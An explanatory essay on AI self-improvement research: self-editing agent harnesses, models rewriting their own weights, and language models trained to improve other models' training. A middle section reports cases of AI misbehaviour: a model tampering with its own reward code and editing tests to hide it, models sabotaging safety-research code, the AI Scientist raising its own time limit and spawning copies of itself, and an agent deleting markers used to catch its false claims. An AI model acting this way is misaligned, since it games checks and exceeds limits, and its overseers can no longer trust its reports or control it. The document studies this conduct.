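A drop in performance does little harm during a search, but it matters once people are using the agent. An agent that edits itself after a failure may fix the failure but break something that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an edit must improve results on failures to outweigh such damage.

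Let $Z$ be the agent's current failure rate, and let $L$ be the contribution to the overall score from doing better where it now fails. On tasks where it now succeeds, let $\delta$ be the largest average change that the developer allows, counting changes in either direction. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

If the agent fails 40% of the time and an edit fixes a quarter of those failures, $L$ is 10 points. With $\delta$ at 10%, the agent can lose at most 6 points on the other 60%, so it gains at least 4 overall. With $\delta$ at 20%, it can lose up to 12 points, so an overall gain is no longer guaranteed, though the edit might still be a good one.

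In practice the developer can only estimate these quantities. Cai and colleagues propose a rule that accepts an edit if the measured improvement on failures is large enough, the measured change elsewhere is small enough, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after allowing for measurement error. In the first case above, an error of 2 points in each estimate cuts the guaranteed gain from 4 points to about half a point. The rule also requires the validation tasks to be a fair sample of what users ask for, and the developer to collect new reference results after each accepted edit, because the agent has changed. If these conditions hold at every step, the guaranteed gains add up with high probability.

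The rule eventually stops accepting edits, even good ones, because it counts the whole allowed change $\delta$ as a possible loss, and a very successful agent has too few failures left to fix to offset that loss. With $\delta$ at 10%, a combined measurement error of 3 points and tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the ceiling on the success rate is about 88%. Cai and colleagues show that a developer can get past this ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual loss instead of assuming the worst. But confirming the remaining gains takes more and more testing as they shrink.

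Another way to keep agents improving is to change the test along with them. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators improve together, though the researchers call this work preliminary.

### Attempts to do without test scores

Since testing is the main expense, some researchers have removed it from the search. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), agents learn from records of earlier self-modifications. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran, their results and the changes it made to the code. An agent reads the latest records, looks for things that went wrong or took too long, and edits a copy of itself, which then makes the next edit.

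The researchers ran two lines of agents for ten generations. They instructed agents in the "capability" line to build tools for things they found difficult, and agents in the "adaptive" line to get better at changing course when something failed. The search used no benchmark tasks or scores. Afterwards, the researchers tested the last agent in each line. The table gives success rates in percent.

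| Test | Model | First agent | Capability agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
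| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The largest gain is ten tasks out of 89, and all the others are seven tasks or fewer, so no single row is convincing. The average of the two agents beats the first agent in all six rows, which is more convincing, but the six rows come from only two searches. With DeepSeek, the edited agents also cost less to run on every test, by up to 38% per task.

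Yang and colleagues compared SelfSearch, which doesn't use test scores, with searches that do, and found that it did about as well for less money. The SelfSearch run with DeepSeek cost \$4.03, and the alternatives cost roughly \$8. But the alternatives chose between versions by their scores on ten tasks, where the standard error of the difference between two scores is around 20 points. They too had almost no useful signal, so matching them is not a demanding test.

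The first agent came from the DGM's published code, and SelfSearch soon added tools to view selected lines and replace exact text, which the DGM had also added when it selected agents by test score. The lack of these tools is obvious to a model that has read a lot of software, and it runs into the problem whenever it edits anything. In the last four generations of the GPT search, though, the agents mostly built better tools for reading the records of their own edits. Without outside tasks, an agent gets better at modifying itself because that is the work it is doing. Whether this helps with other work depends on how much that work has in common with self-modification.

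Self-modification can also work with much shorter records. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE, in which an agent reads its own code and a brief history of earlier edits that gives only the instruction and reasons for each one. The agent looks for limitations in the code, proposes several improvements, and implements each one separately, starting from the same parent program. It then compares the resulting programs, works out which changes duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes a single new version that combines the compatible ones. Fixed checks test whether the new version runs and can still use its tools, but not how well it solves problems. If the new version fails, the system keeps the parent.

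On 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, both less than two tasks above ELITE, but ELITE finished 8.8 times as fast as the DGM and 3.2 times as fast as HGM. When Ren and colleagues removed the check on the separate programs, performance collapsed. ELITE therefore replaces the test score with the model's own judgement of code and a basic check that the program works.

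This partly answers the sceptic's complaint about data. A model's training data may include few records of AIs changing themselves, but it includes a great deal of software, which seems to be enough for the model to find the first improvements to a simple harness. That training would presumably help less with an agent that skilled engineers had already refined, because the remaining faults are harder to see by reading the code. People still needed a test to discover that ELITE's changes had helped.

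### Whether selection counts as a reward

A test score acts partly like a reward. In the DGM, it makes some versions more likely to have descendants, much as a reward makes some outputs more likely. But selection preserves useful changes only in the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weights were the same after 80 rounds as they were at the start. If someone put the model back into the first harness, it would be no better at editing itself than before, and no more inclined to try.

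Unlike Schmidhuber's learners from the 1990s, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does not modify itself more often when doing so improves results, because it makes one new version per round throughout.

A harness's text could still include instructions that lead the agent to modify itself. If an edit added an instruction to build a new tool whenever the same error occurs twice, and this raised the score, that version would probably have more descendants, and they would inherit the instruction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent called Live-SWE-agent that already changes its own tools while it works on a problem. But because the habit would come from the harness, the model would lose it in a different one.

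A developer could train the model itself on the archive to give it the habit of modifying its own code. Each entry links a parent's code and test logs to a proposed change, the new code and the child's score, and the archive includes many changes that didn't help. But one run of the DGM produces at most 80 of these records, and most of the scores come from 60 tasks or fewer. With so few tasks, the standard error of the difference between a parent's score and its child's can be about 9 points, so the recorded gain or loss from a small edit is mostly luck. Since the agents attempt the same tasks, a developer could compare parent and child task by task to recover some of the information lost in the overall scores.

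## Tests of models that were never trained to modify themselves

A model that can program and solve mathematics problems may already have most of the skills it needs to modify itself. If so, nobody would have to reward self-modification specifically. Researchers can test this by giving an existing model access to its own weights and asking it to improve them. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* with Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights. They report that the model got better at mathematics by using code to rewrite some of its weights, without any training.

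### A session on the model's own weights

The model begins with its own graded answers to a set of practice problems. It then takes one action per turn. It can run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, answer practice problems with the edited weights, or look at its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that a network calculates for each token at each layer. The Python session blocks gradients and optimisers, so the model can't train itself. It may run code up to 200 times and make up to 20 "forward passes", each producing up to 512 answers.

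An edit affects only the test runs that the model requests. The model reasons with its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

In one session, 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it took too long to stop. It averaged its hidden states at layer 8 over 20 finished answers and over 20 unfinished ones, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction $u$. The model then edited the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output, replacing each matrix $W$ with

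$$W' = W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Suppose a layer outputs just two numbers, 10 and 4, and $u$ points along the first. The edit changes the output to 9.5 and 4. In the real network $u$ combines thousands of numbers, but the edit still reduces the layer's output by 5% along the direction that separates unfinished answers from finished ones and leaves the rest unchanged.

Fan and colleagues supplied a helper function for this kind of edit, and the model chose the layer, the answers to compare and the strength of the edit. It first tried layers 56 and 48, where the difference between the two groups of answers was larger, but most of those edits made the model worse.

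The model tests an edit with a paired test, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. In the last test of the layer 8 edit, each set of weights answered 39 problems three times, giving 117 pairs of answers. Only the edited weights were right in 14 pairs, and only the original weights were right in 4, a net gain of 10 correct answers, or 8.5 percentage points. Some of these differences were due to chance, because the same weights and seeds don't always produce the same answer.

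At the end, the model submits its edit or withdraws it. Its instructions are to submit the edit only if it clearly reduces the failure without lowering accuracy. In a later version of the experiment, the program that runs the session also tests the edit once on practice problems the model can't see, and the model gets the result before it decides.

### What the gains consist of

On 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, the layer 8 edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. An edit with no effect would produce a gain that large about 4% of the time.

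The later version did better. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Luck is not a plausible explanation for either gain. The third edit raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could be luck, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom.

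Fan and colleagues describe the model as diagnosing its failure and rewriting the weights behind it, which fits the layer 8 edit. The best edit, however, was much cruder. It added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text, and the setting affects how quickly earlier text fades from that summary. A short program that tried a few values for each such setting might have found the same improvement.

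Most of the gain probably comes from finishing more answers. In a separate session where the model had up to 16,384 tokens per answer, it got 61.7% of its practice problems right at the start and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. Only about 3% of its answers were finished and wrong, so better mathematics could have improved the score very little. The best edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens. This is still useful, because raising the token limit would use more computation on every hard problem and the edit doesn't.

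The gains also don't build on each other. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rises over eight sessions, but every session starts from the original weights, and each new edit replaces the previous one. Three unrelated edits with different gains would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. Unlike SEAL, which used the results of self-edits to train the model that wrote them, this experiment starts session 8 with the same model as session 1.

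### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The table also includes the larger model's two sessions in the earlier version of the experiment.

| Model | Token limit during the session | What it did | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,384 | Made no edit | Unchanged |
| 4B | 16,384 | Made edits by guesswork, then withdrew them | Unchanged |
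| 9B | 16,384 | Submitted an edit made mostly by adding random noise | 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B | 16,384 | Weakened a direction in five layers, then withdrew the edit | Unchanged |
| 27B | 4,096 | Weakened a direction in layer 8 and submitted the edit | 57.2% to 58.3% |

The paper concludes that the ability emerges with scale. But no model improved itself at the 16,384-token limit, the only limit they all shared. The 27B model succeeded when shorter answers let it run more tests, but the smaller models were never tested that way. Each smaller model also had only one complete session on its own weights.

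Nine in ten of the 2B model's code runs failed, and it wrote that it was a text model with no weights to edit. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests in which its edited weights solved no problems, and it kept adding edits until almost the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so those tests couldn't detect a loss of accuracy. The 27B model read its hidden states before editing and dropped changes that its tests didn't support. So the 27B model seems to have been better at running experiments, a skill it could have learned from work that had nothing to do with its own weights.

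A session may fail because the model is bad at editing or because no good edit exists. To separate these causes, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of its values, and the copy solved no problems afterward. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt.

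The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others the model checked. The model then capped extreme values in the damaged matrix and 19 others, which brought the copy to 33.0% on held-out problems, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have brought it to 55.0%, so the model found the fault, but its unnecessary changes removed much of the benefit. The repair also worked on tasks with images, although the model had tested it only on text.

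This is good debugging, but the fault was easy to spot. Noise at 20 or 60 times the usual spread had left the copy about as accurate as before, so the researchers had to use something extreme to break it. All of the models come from one family, and the edits to undamaged weights were tested on mathematics. The Rio Times found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026.

Even if the results hold up, the sessions provide much of what the sceptic says is missing. The model has access to its weights, graded feedback and an instruction to improve itself. The instruction even recommends studying the failed answers, finding the components responsible and comparing the weights with and without the edit. The results would therefore show only that a model can edit itself when asked, without having been rewarded for doing so.

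### GPT-6 Astra and the weights of other networks

Fan and colleagues were following up *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026 by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT. In its best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the loops to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

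The small model reached its 32,768-token limit on 93% of the problems before the edit and on 33.1% afterwards, according to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news article. The share of finished answers therefore rose by about 60 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 40, which suggests that Astra reduced the looping without teaching the model any mathematics. When the MIT researchers tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, they found no significant improvement.

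Astra could run code and test the small model, so it wasn't working from the numbers alone. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the concern that an editor that searches for long enough can improve a benchmark result without understanding the network. In the tests for *WeightBench* (2026), models still lacked the precision to patch large language models without damaging their other abilities.

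The MIT researchers also had Astra write small networks from scratch, in a single reply and with no tools. One had 20,486 weights and played a version of the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Their three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the MIT one scored 517. Astra also did well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it wasn't copying a network from memory.

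These networks look different from trained ones. Only 815 of the weights in the MIT network were non-zero, and they worked as on/off switches that carried out a simple program, which worked out where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. Two models translated the Breakout network back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Astra did much worse when there was no simple program to encode. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average picture of each digit and 96.7% for ordinary training.

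A language model can write a network's weights directly when the network is small and the task has a short set of rules. A large language model's own weights come from training, with no such rules to write them from, and successful edits to those weights have relied on measuring and testing.

### Where the skill came from

Goworek and colleagues also tested earlier models to see when the ability appeared. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 in Breakout, but the network it wrote for the same game scored only about 31. Astra, released in September, could write both. The researchers suspect that the improvement came from later training rather than a new round of pretraining, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens between the models before and after the improvement. Companies often change this when they pretrain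 a new model, though they don't have to.

Their main possible explanation is reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which rewards a model for sticking with a long problem and assembling parts that work together. If that's right, ordinary training rewarded the skills behind weight editing, even though no one set out to train weight editing. This is only a guess, because outsiders can't see what the companies trained on, and Goworek and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have practised similar tasks.

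Pretraining text must also have contributed. It contains research papers on how networks work, the code of training programs and long discussions of why particular training runs failed. Many machine learning papers include an ablation table, which lists how a system's score changed when researchers removed or altered one part of it. Each row pairs a change with its measured effect, which is close to the data the sceptic thought was missing, although people made these changes, and they made them to systems other than the model itself.

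Models do seem to use this material. Astra multiplied certain weight matrices together to locate the parts of a small network that copy earlier text, a published technique that the MIT researchers had never mentioned to it. Researchers had also published the method of weakening a direction well before Qwen3.5 came out. But the 27B model could not have learned from any text that layer 8 was a better place to edit than layer 56, so it had to find that out by experiment.

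### Changes that nobody asked for

A model can have these skills but use them on itself only when told to. To learn whether it would use them on its own initiative, researchers have to test it without that instruction.

The best-known early experiment is reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. They trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly, first through flattery and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they put the model in an isolated test where it could change the code that calculated its own reward. The model had not been trained on that test, and nobody asked it to change the code.

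The model altered its reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those, it also changed the code's tests in a way that hid the alteration. A model given ordinary helpfulness training, without the dishonest tasks, never altered its reward code in 100,000 attempts. The milder cheating had therefore occasionally generalised to a kind of self-modification that the researchers never rewarded. Training the model to stop cheating on the early tasks made the tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

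The model is old and the researchers built the tasks to be easy to cheat on, so the rate of one in 730 isn't a reliable estimate for current systems. Later work suggests that the series of dishonest tasks isn't essential. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid and colleagues showed several OpenAI models their earlier attempts and scores, and some began to game the tasks with no change to their weights. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on its high-scoring outputs, it sometimes edited its reward function.

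MacDiarmid and colleagues returned to the question in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, and reinforcement learning then made cheating a habit. The model also began to behave badly in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Preventing the cheating helped, as did making the safety training more varied. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks also helped, apparently because the model then had less reason to treat cheating as part of a general pattern of bad behaviour.

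Another case from 2024 may have a less sinister explanation. The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI developed with academic researchers, used language models to propose machine learning experiments, write the code and run it. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. The developers recommended running such systems in a restricted environment.

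Programmers often raise time limits, and pretraining text contains many examples. A model that has learned to continue such text could therefore raise its own time limit without any interest in its freedom or future performance, even though people often cite this edit as an example of an AI escaping its constraints. The edit also changed only the code for one experiment and left the language model's weights alone, so it is at most a marginal case of self-modification. The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers used to detect its false claims, although that system had at least prompted the agent to edit its own code.

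The example shows that pretraining can give a model some of the disposition to modify itself, as well as the skill. If people usually respond to a certain error by changing a setting, a model is likely to try that too, even when the setting belongs to its own harness and the model has no plan to improve itself.

None of these experiments measures how often a current model would improve itself unprompted. Fan and colleagues asked for the edits, and Denison and colleagues counted tampering with a reward, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at its work. In a direct test, researchers would give a model a series of ordinary tasks and permission to change its harness, without mentioning self-improvement. They would then count the useful changes the model kept for later tasks.

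Even a low count could matter if the model were still in training. An action that occurs once in 730 attempts would occur about 1,400 times in a million, so reinforcement learning could make it more common if the action raised the recorded reward.

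## Training on the results of AI research experiments

A model that learned to improve the training code of other models could use the same skill on the code that trains its successor. Nobody would have to reward it for modifying itself, only for the results of experiments on other models. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their system, LM2LM, trained Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, to propose better ways of training small language models.

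### The reward for a proposal

In each task, the model that writes proposals, called the proposer, receives a small target model, a training budget and a reference configuration, which is the standard way of training that target. It also sees up to eight earlier proposals for the same task, with their results. It might propose a different optimiser or a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. GPT-6 Astra turns the proposal into working code, which trains the target from scratch.

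The reward is based on the gain

$$g = b - \ell$$

where $b$ is the validation loss with the reference configuration and $\ell$ is the validation loss after the proposed change. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't train on. For targets that predict the next token, the unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions. If the reference configuration ends at 1.375 bits per byte and the changed one at 1.360, the gain is 0.015.

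Some tasks leave much more room for improvement than others, so the training program divides each gain by a typical amount for its task and limits the result to between −6 and 6. It adds a small bonus for kinds of change that are uncommon among proposals for the same task, ranks repeats below new proposals, and gives −6 to a proposal that Astra can't implement.

### Replacing most of the experiments with predictions

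Measuring every gain would be very expensive. Lin and colleagues consider a training run with 100 updates, 32 states per update and 8 proposals per state, where a state is a task together with its history of earlier proposals. That requires

$$100 \times 32 \times 8 = 25{,}600$$

training runs. A target with 486 million weights takes about 45 GPU-hours to train on 8 billion tokens, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip. At that rate the total is 1,152,000 GPU-hours, which would cost over \$16 million. This is probably on the high side, because the 300 real experiments they used as data averaged about 14 GPU-hours each. But even at 14 hours the bill would be about \$5 million.

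They used a surrogate reward instead. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, reads the task, the proposal and a set of records from real experiments, and predicts the gain. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that language models can make useful predictions of this kind. GPT-6 Sol's weights stay fixed, so it learns about the experiments only from the records in its prompt, which initially number 100.

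The surrogate mainly has to get the order of the eight proposals for each state roughly right. The training program compares each proposal's predicted result with the average of the eight, so if the surrogate overestimates all eight by the same amount, the error cancels out.

Errors in how the surrogate ranks proposals are more serious, because training makes overrated proposals more common. To correct these errors, the researchers paused training after 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 updates and ran some of the proposals that the surrogate rated highest. They added the 100 measured gains to the surrogate's records. The proposer wrote 24,576 proposals during training, about 0.4% of which led to a real experiment. The real runs, the predictions and the reinforcement learning together cost about \$56,000.

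### Results on held-out tasks

The held-out tasks used combinations of model size and training budget that hadn't appeared in training. Seven involved models that predict the next token, and three involved diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. The researchers used these tasks to build 78 states with different histories. Each system wrote four proposals per state, and this time the researchers tested every valid proposal in a real training run. The table gives the average reduction in loss and the share of proposals that increased the loss, both in percent.

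| Proposer | Loss reduction, next-token | Worse, next-token | Loss reduction, diffusion | Worse, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −0.75 | 70.4 | −1.25 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 0.25 | 40.8 | 1.22 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on 300 past proposals | −1.01 | 71.5 | −0.90 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on the 114 that helped | −2.43 | 66.5 | −1.09 | 52.8 |
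| GPT-6 Sol | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.60 | 38.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 0.46 | 29.6 | 1.49 | 0.0 |
| LM2LM | 1.28 | 39.2 | 2.15 | 7.6 |

The model's typical proposal made the target worse before training and better afterwards. The trained model's proposals also beat GPT-6 Sol's on average, even though GPT-6 Sol had supplied the rewards. This is possible because recognising a good proposal can be easier than writing one, and the model was trained on GPT-6 Sol's judgements of thousands of proposals. A useful further comparison would be to have GPT-6 Sol write many proposals and submit the four it rated highest, which would use the same judgement without any training.

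LM2LM led on average on next-token models, but not consistently. Against GPT-6 Sol with records, it had the better average on only 51.7% of the states. About 79% of its total gain came from 12 of the 60 states, all involving the Qwen3 family of models. Without those 12, its average gain was 0.0044 bits per byte, compared with 0.0031 for the best of the other systems. On NanoChat, the one task from another family, LM2LM's proposals slightly raised the loss on average, and it lost to GPT-6 Sol with records on all 17 states.

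In a harder test, the researchers trained the proposer again without any Qwen3 tasks and removed all Qwen3 results from the surrogate's records. LM2LM still gained 0.0537 bits per byte on the 12 Qwen3 states, or about 4% of the loss. GPT-6 Sol gained 0.0216 with records from the other families and 0.0202 without them.

This shows that the proposer learned something that carried over to models it hadn't trained on. But the 12 states come from only two tasks, and the Qwen3 targets use the same training text and evaluation as another family that stayed in the training set. The large gains also suggest that the reference configuration suited these small models badly, which left as much room for improvement as the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple first harness did.

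In LM2LM, fine-tuning on past proposals failed. On next-token models, both fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model, even when the training set contained only proposals that had helped. The same 300 records were useful when the model could read them in its prompt. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to copy changes without teaching it where they work, which may take more than a few hundred examples. SEAL's model did improve after fine-tuning on 50 successful self-edits per round, but it had written those itself. Most of LM2LM's 300 proposals came from a library prepared by the researchers, so they may have been harder to learn from.

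### What happens without corrections

Lin and colleagues extended training to 128 updates and compared the corrected surrogate with an uncorrected one that kept its first 100 records throughout. They measured how often each surrogate ordered a pair of proposals correctly, which random guessing would do half the time. The uncorrected surrogate got 72% of pairs right after 16 updates and 37% after 128. The corrected one still got 61% right after 128 updates.

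An accuracy below 50% means the surrogate rated the worse proposal higher more often than not. Training had probably caused this by selecting for proposals that the surrogate rated highly. Some of those proposals were good, but others had high ratings only because of the surrogate's mistakes. As the mistakes became more common, a high rating became a sign that the surrogate had overrated the proposal.

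One such mistake involved changing the number of tokens processed in each update of the NanoChat models. The first 100 records had no example of this change. The surrogate gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, when its real value was about −1.46. Without corrections, the change's share of the NanoChat proposals in training rose from about 30% to 79% after 64 updates. In the corrected version, the researchers tested seven proposals that included the change, and five made the loss worse. Its share in that version had fallen to 8% after 64 updates.

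The choice of proposals to test also matters. When the researchers picked them at random, the average gain on next-token models fell from 0.0171 to 0.0108 bits per byte. Giving the surrogate 100 extra records at the start and never correcting it did better, with a gain of 0.0148. In one random test, replacing part of the attention mechanism had helped a model from another family, OLMo. The surrogate began to favour this change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the held-out OLMo proposals and made the loss worse on average. If a single misleading record can have this much effect, the differences between these versions may be partly luck.

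Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, worked out how surrogate errors affect training. They divide the error into a bias, which stays the same however often the surrogate scores a proposal, and random noise. If $B$ is the largest bias and $\sigma$ the largest standard deviation of the noise, then after $T$ updates

$$\text{distance from the best possible score} \le \varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2)$$

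under standard mathematical assumptions. The first term shrinks as training continues. The noise term is smaller if each update is smaller, because the random errors then average out over more updates. Neither more training nor smaller updates reduces the bias term.

World Model RL (WMRL) trains agents to write and improve programs for research tasks, which usually involve training a model on a dataset. A surrogate model predicts the programs' scores, and about 10% of the groups of programs are actually run. WMRL uses the real results to convert the surrogate's scores into more realistic ones, and gives the real results more influence when the surrogate's predictions get worse. Training was three to four times as fast as with real runs alone, and the agents did at least as well. Agents with 4 billion and 9 billion weights beat open models with 48 billion and 120 billion on held-out tests.

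WMRL's conversion can change the size of the scores but can't reverse their order. If the surrogate consistently scored the worse proposals higher, the conversion could only bring the scores closer together, and WMRL would have to rely on the real runs. LM2LM instead gives the surrogate new evidence, which can reverse its assessment of a particular change, as happened with the NanoChat proposals.

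### Training on real results

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained Qwen3-30B without a surrogate to suggest ideas for two problems. One was to train a small language model to the lowest possible loss in 25 minutes. The other was to improve Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, when training a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve maths problems. A language model turned each idea into code, and the measured result was the reward. For the first problem, each update required testing 128 ideas on eight chips each, using 1,024 chips at once.

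The average reward rose on both problems. On the maths problem it rose from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds, although unmodified GRPO scored 0.480. Ideas whose code failed received a reward of 0, which lowered the average. The best idea in each round didn't reliably improve.

Much of the improvement may have come from ideas that were easier to implement. On the language model problem, the reward was 1 divided by the loss, so the unmodified program would have earned about 0.307. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, or from 63% to 80% of that figure. The same rise would have occurred if every working idea had only matched the unmodified program and the share of ideas that worked had risen from 63% to 80%.

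The ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas involved swapping one standard layer for another or averaging the weights saved at different points in training. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 did. The model's reasoning also got shorter, probably because long reasoning tended to lead to complicated ideas, which failed more often.

LM2LM did better on this point. After training, the best of its four proposals for each next-token state gained 0.0234 bits per byte on average, up from 0.0114 before. Its rewards for uncommon changes may have helped, but Si and colleagues briefly tried a penalty for similar ideas and saw no clear benefit. LM2LM also had an easier problem, because its proposer chose from a library of allowed changes, while Qwen3-30B could suggest anything.

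Si and colleagues got better results from a search that, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, didn't train the model proposing the ideas. For ten rounds, stronger models read the results of earlier experiments and suggested new ones. The best idea raised the maths score from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's 68.8% in a Stanford course that set the same problem. Another idea cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

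Running real experiments doesn't prevent reward hacking either. During early development, several changes to the attention mechanism gave the small model access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time, so that later changes couldn't expose those tokens.

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, claim a more direct success. They say they used reinforcement learning to train an agent that edits a training program, and that it reached 2.681 bits per byte, against 2.734 for an agent without such training. But there are good reasons to doubt this:

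- They say they fine-tuned the attention layers of Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic hasn't released.
- The agent without reinforcement learning used a different model, GPT-4o, so even a real difference might have nothing to do with the training.
- Their main definition of the reward has the wrong sign and would punish improvements, although a later listing of the algorithm has the right one.
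- They say that stopping bad runs early allowed 1.35 times as many experiments, but their formula and figures give about 1.52.
- The abstract mentions about 300 experiments overnight, and the results table lists 101.

The paper gives no error bars and lists "Claude AI" of "Deepmind" as an author, although Claude is Anthropic's model. The paper describes how someone could run such an experiment, but its numbers aren't reliable evidence that the method works.

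### Which data show that a change helps

The best data for the sceptic's question come from pairs of runs that differ only in the change under test.

| Source | What it shows about a change | What it leaves out | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A measured benefit, often with the effect of removing each part | Most failed attempts, and many settings where the change doesn't help | Almost anyone |
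| Code histories | Which changes engineers kept, and sometimes why | Usually the measured effect, especially when several changes arrive together | Anyone for open projects, otherwise the developer |
| Experiment logs with failures | What happened in each attempt, including crashes | A fair comparison, if the attempts differ in several ways | Groups that run many experiments and save the logs |
| Matched before-and-after runs | The effect of a change from a known starting point | The effect at other sizes, and the role of luck unless someone repeats the runs | Whoever paid for the runs |

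Wang and colleagues measured how much experimental records add to what a model learns from papers and public code in pretraining. They collected 2,653 records of experiments, each with a starting configuration, a change and its measured gain. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from changes it hadn't seen, and scored how well the predicted order matched the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across five kinds of experiment, the average score was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same kind of experiment.

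Records mattered more than the choice of model. On one set of experiments, the worst of 13 models scored 0.64 with records, just above the best model's 0.62 without them. Making Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the score to 0.89 even with the least reasoning. This supports part of the sceptic's complaint, because public text leaves out much of what a model needs to know.

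Failed experiments are a large part of what papers leave out. LM2LM's 300 experiments tested changes that researchers had reason to think might work, but only 114 lowered the loss. A change can also help one family of models and not another. In earlier tests, a different schedule for lowering the learning rate improved all 15 runs with OLMo models but only one of eight with Marin models. Marin's standard schedule already lowered the rate to zero, so there was little left to gain. Someone who read only about the OLMo runs would expect the change to help Marin too.

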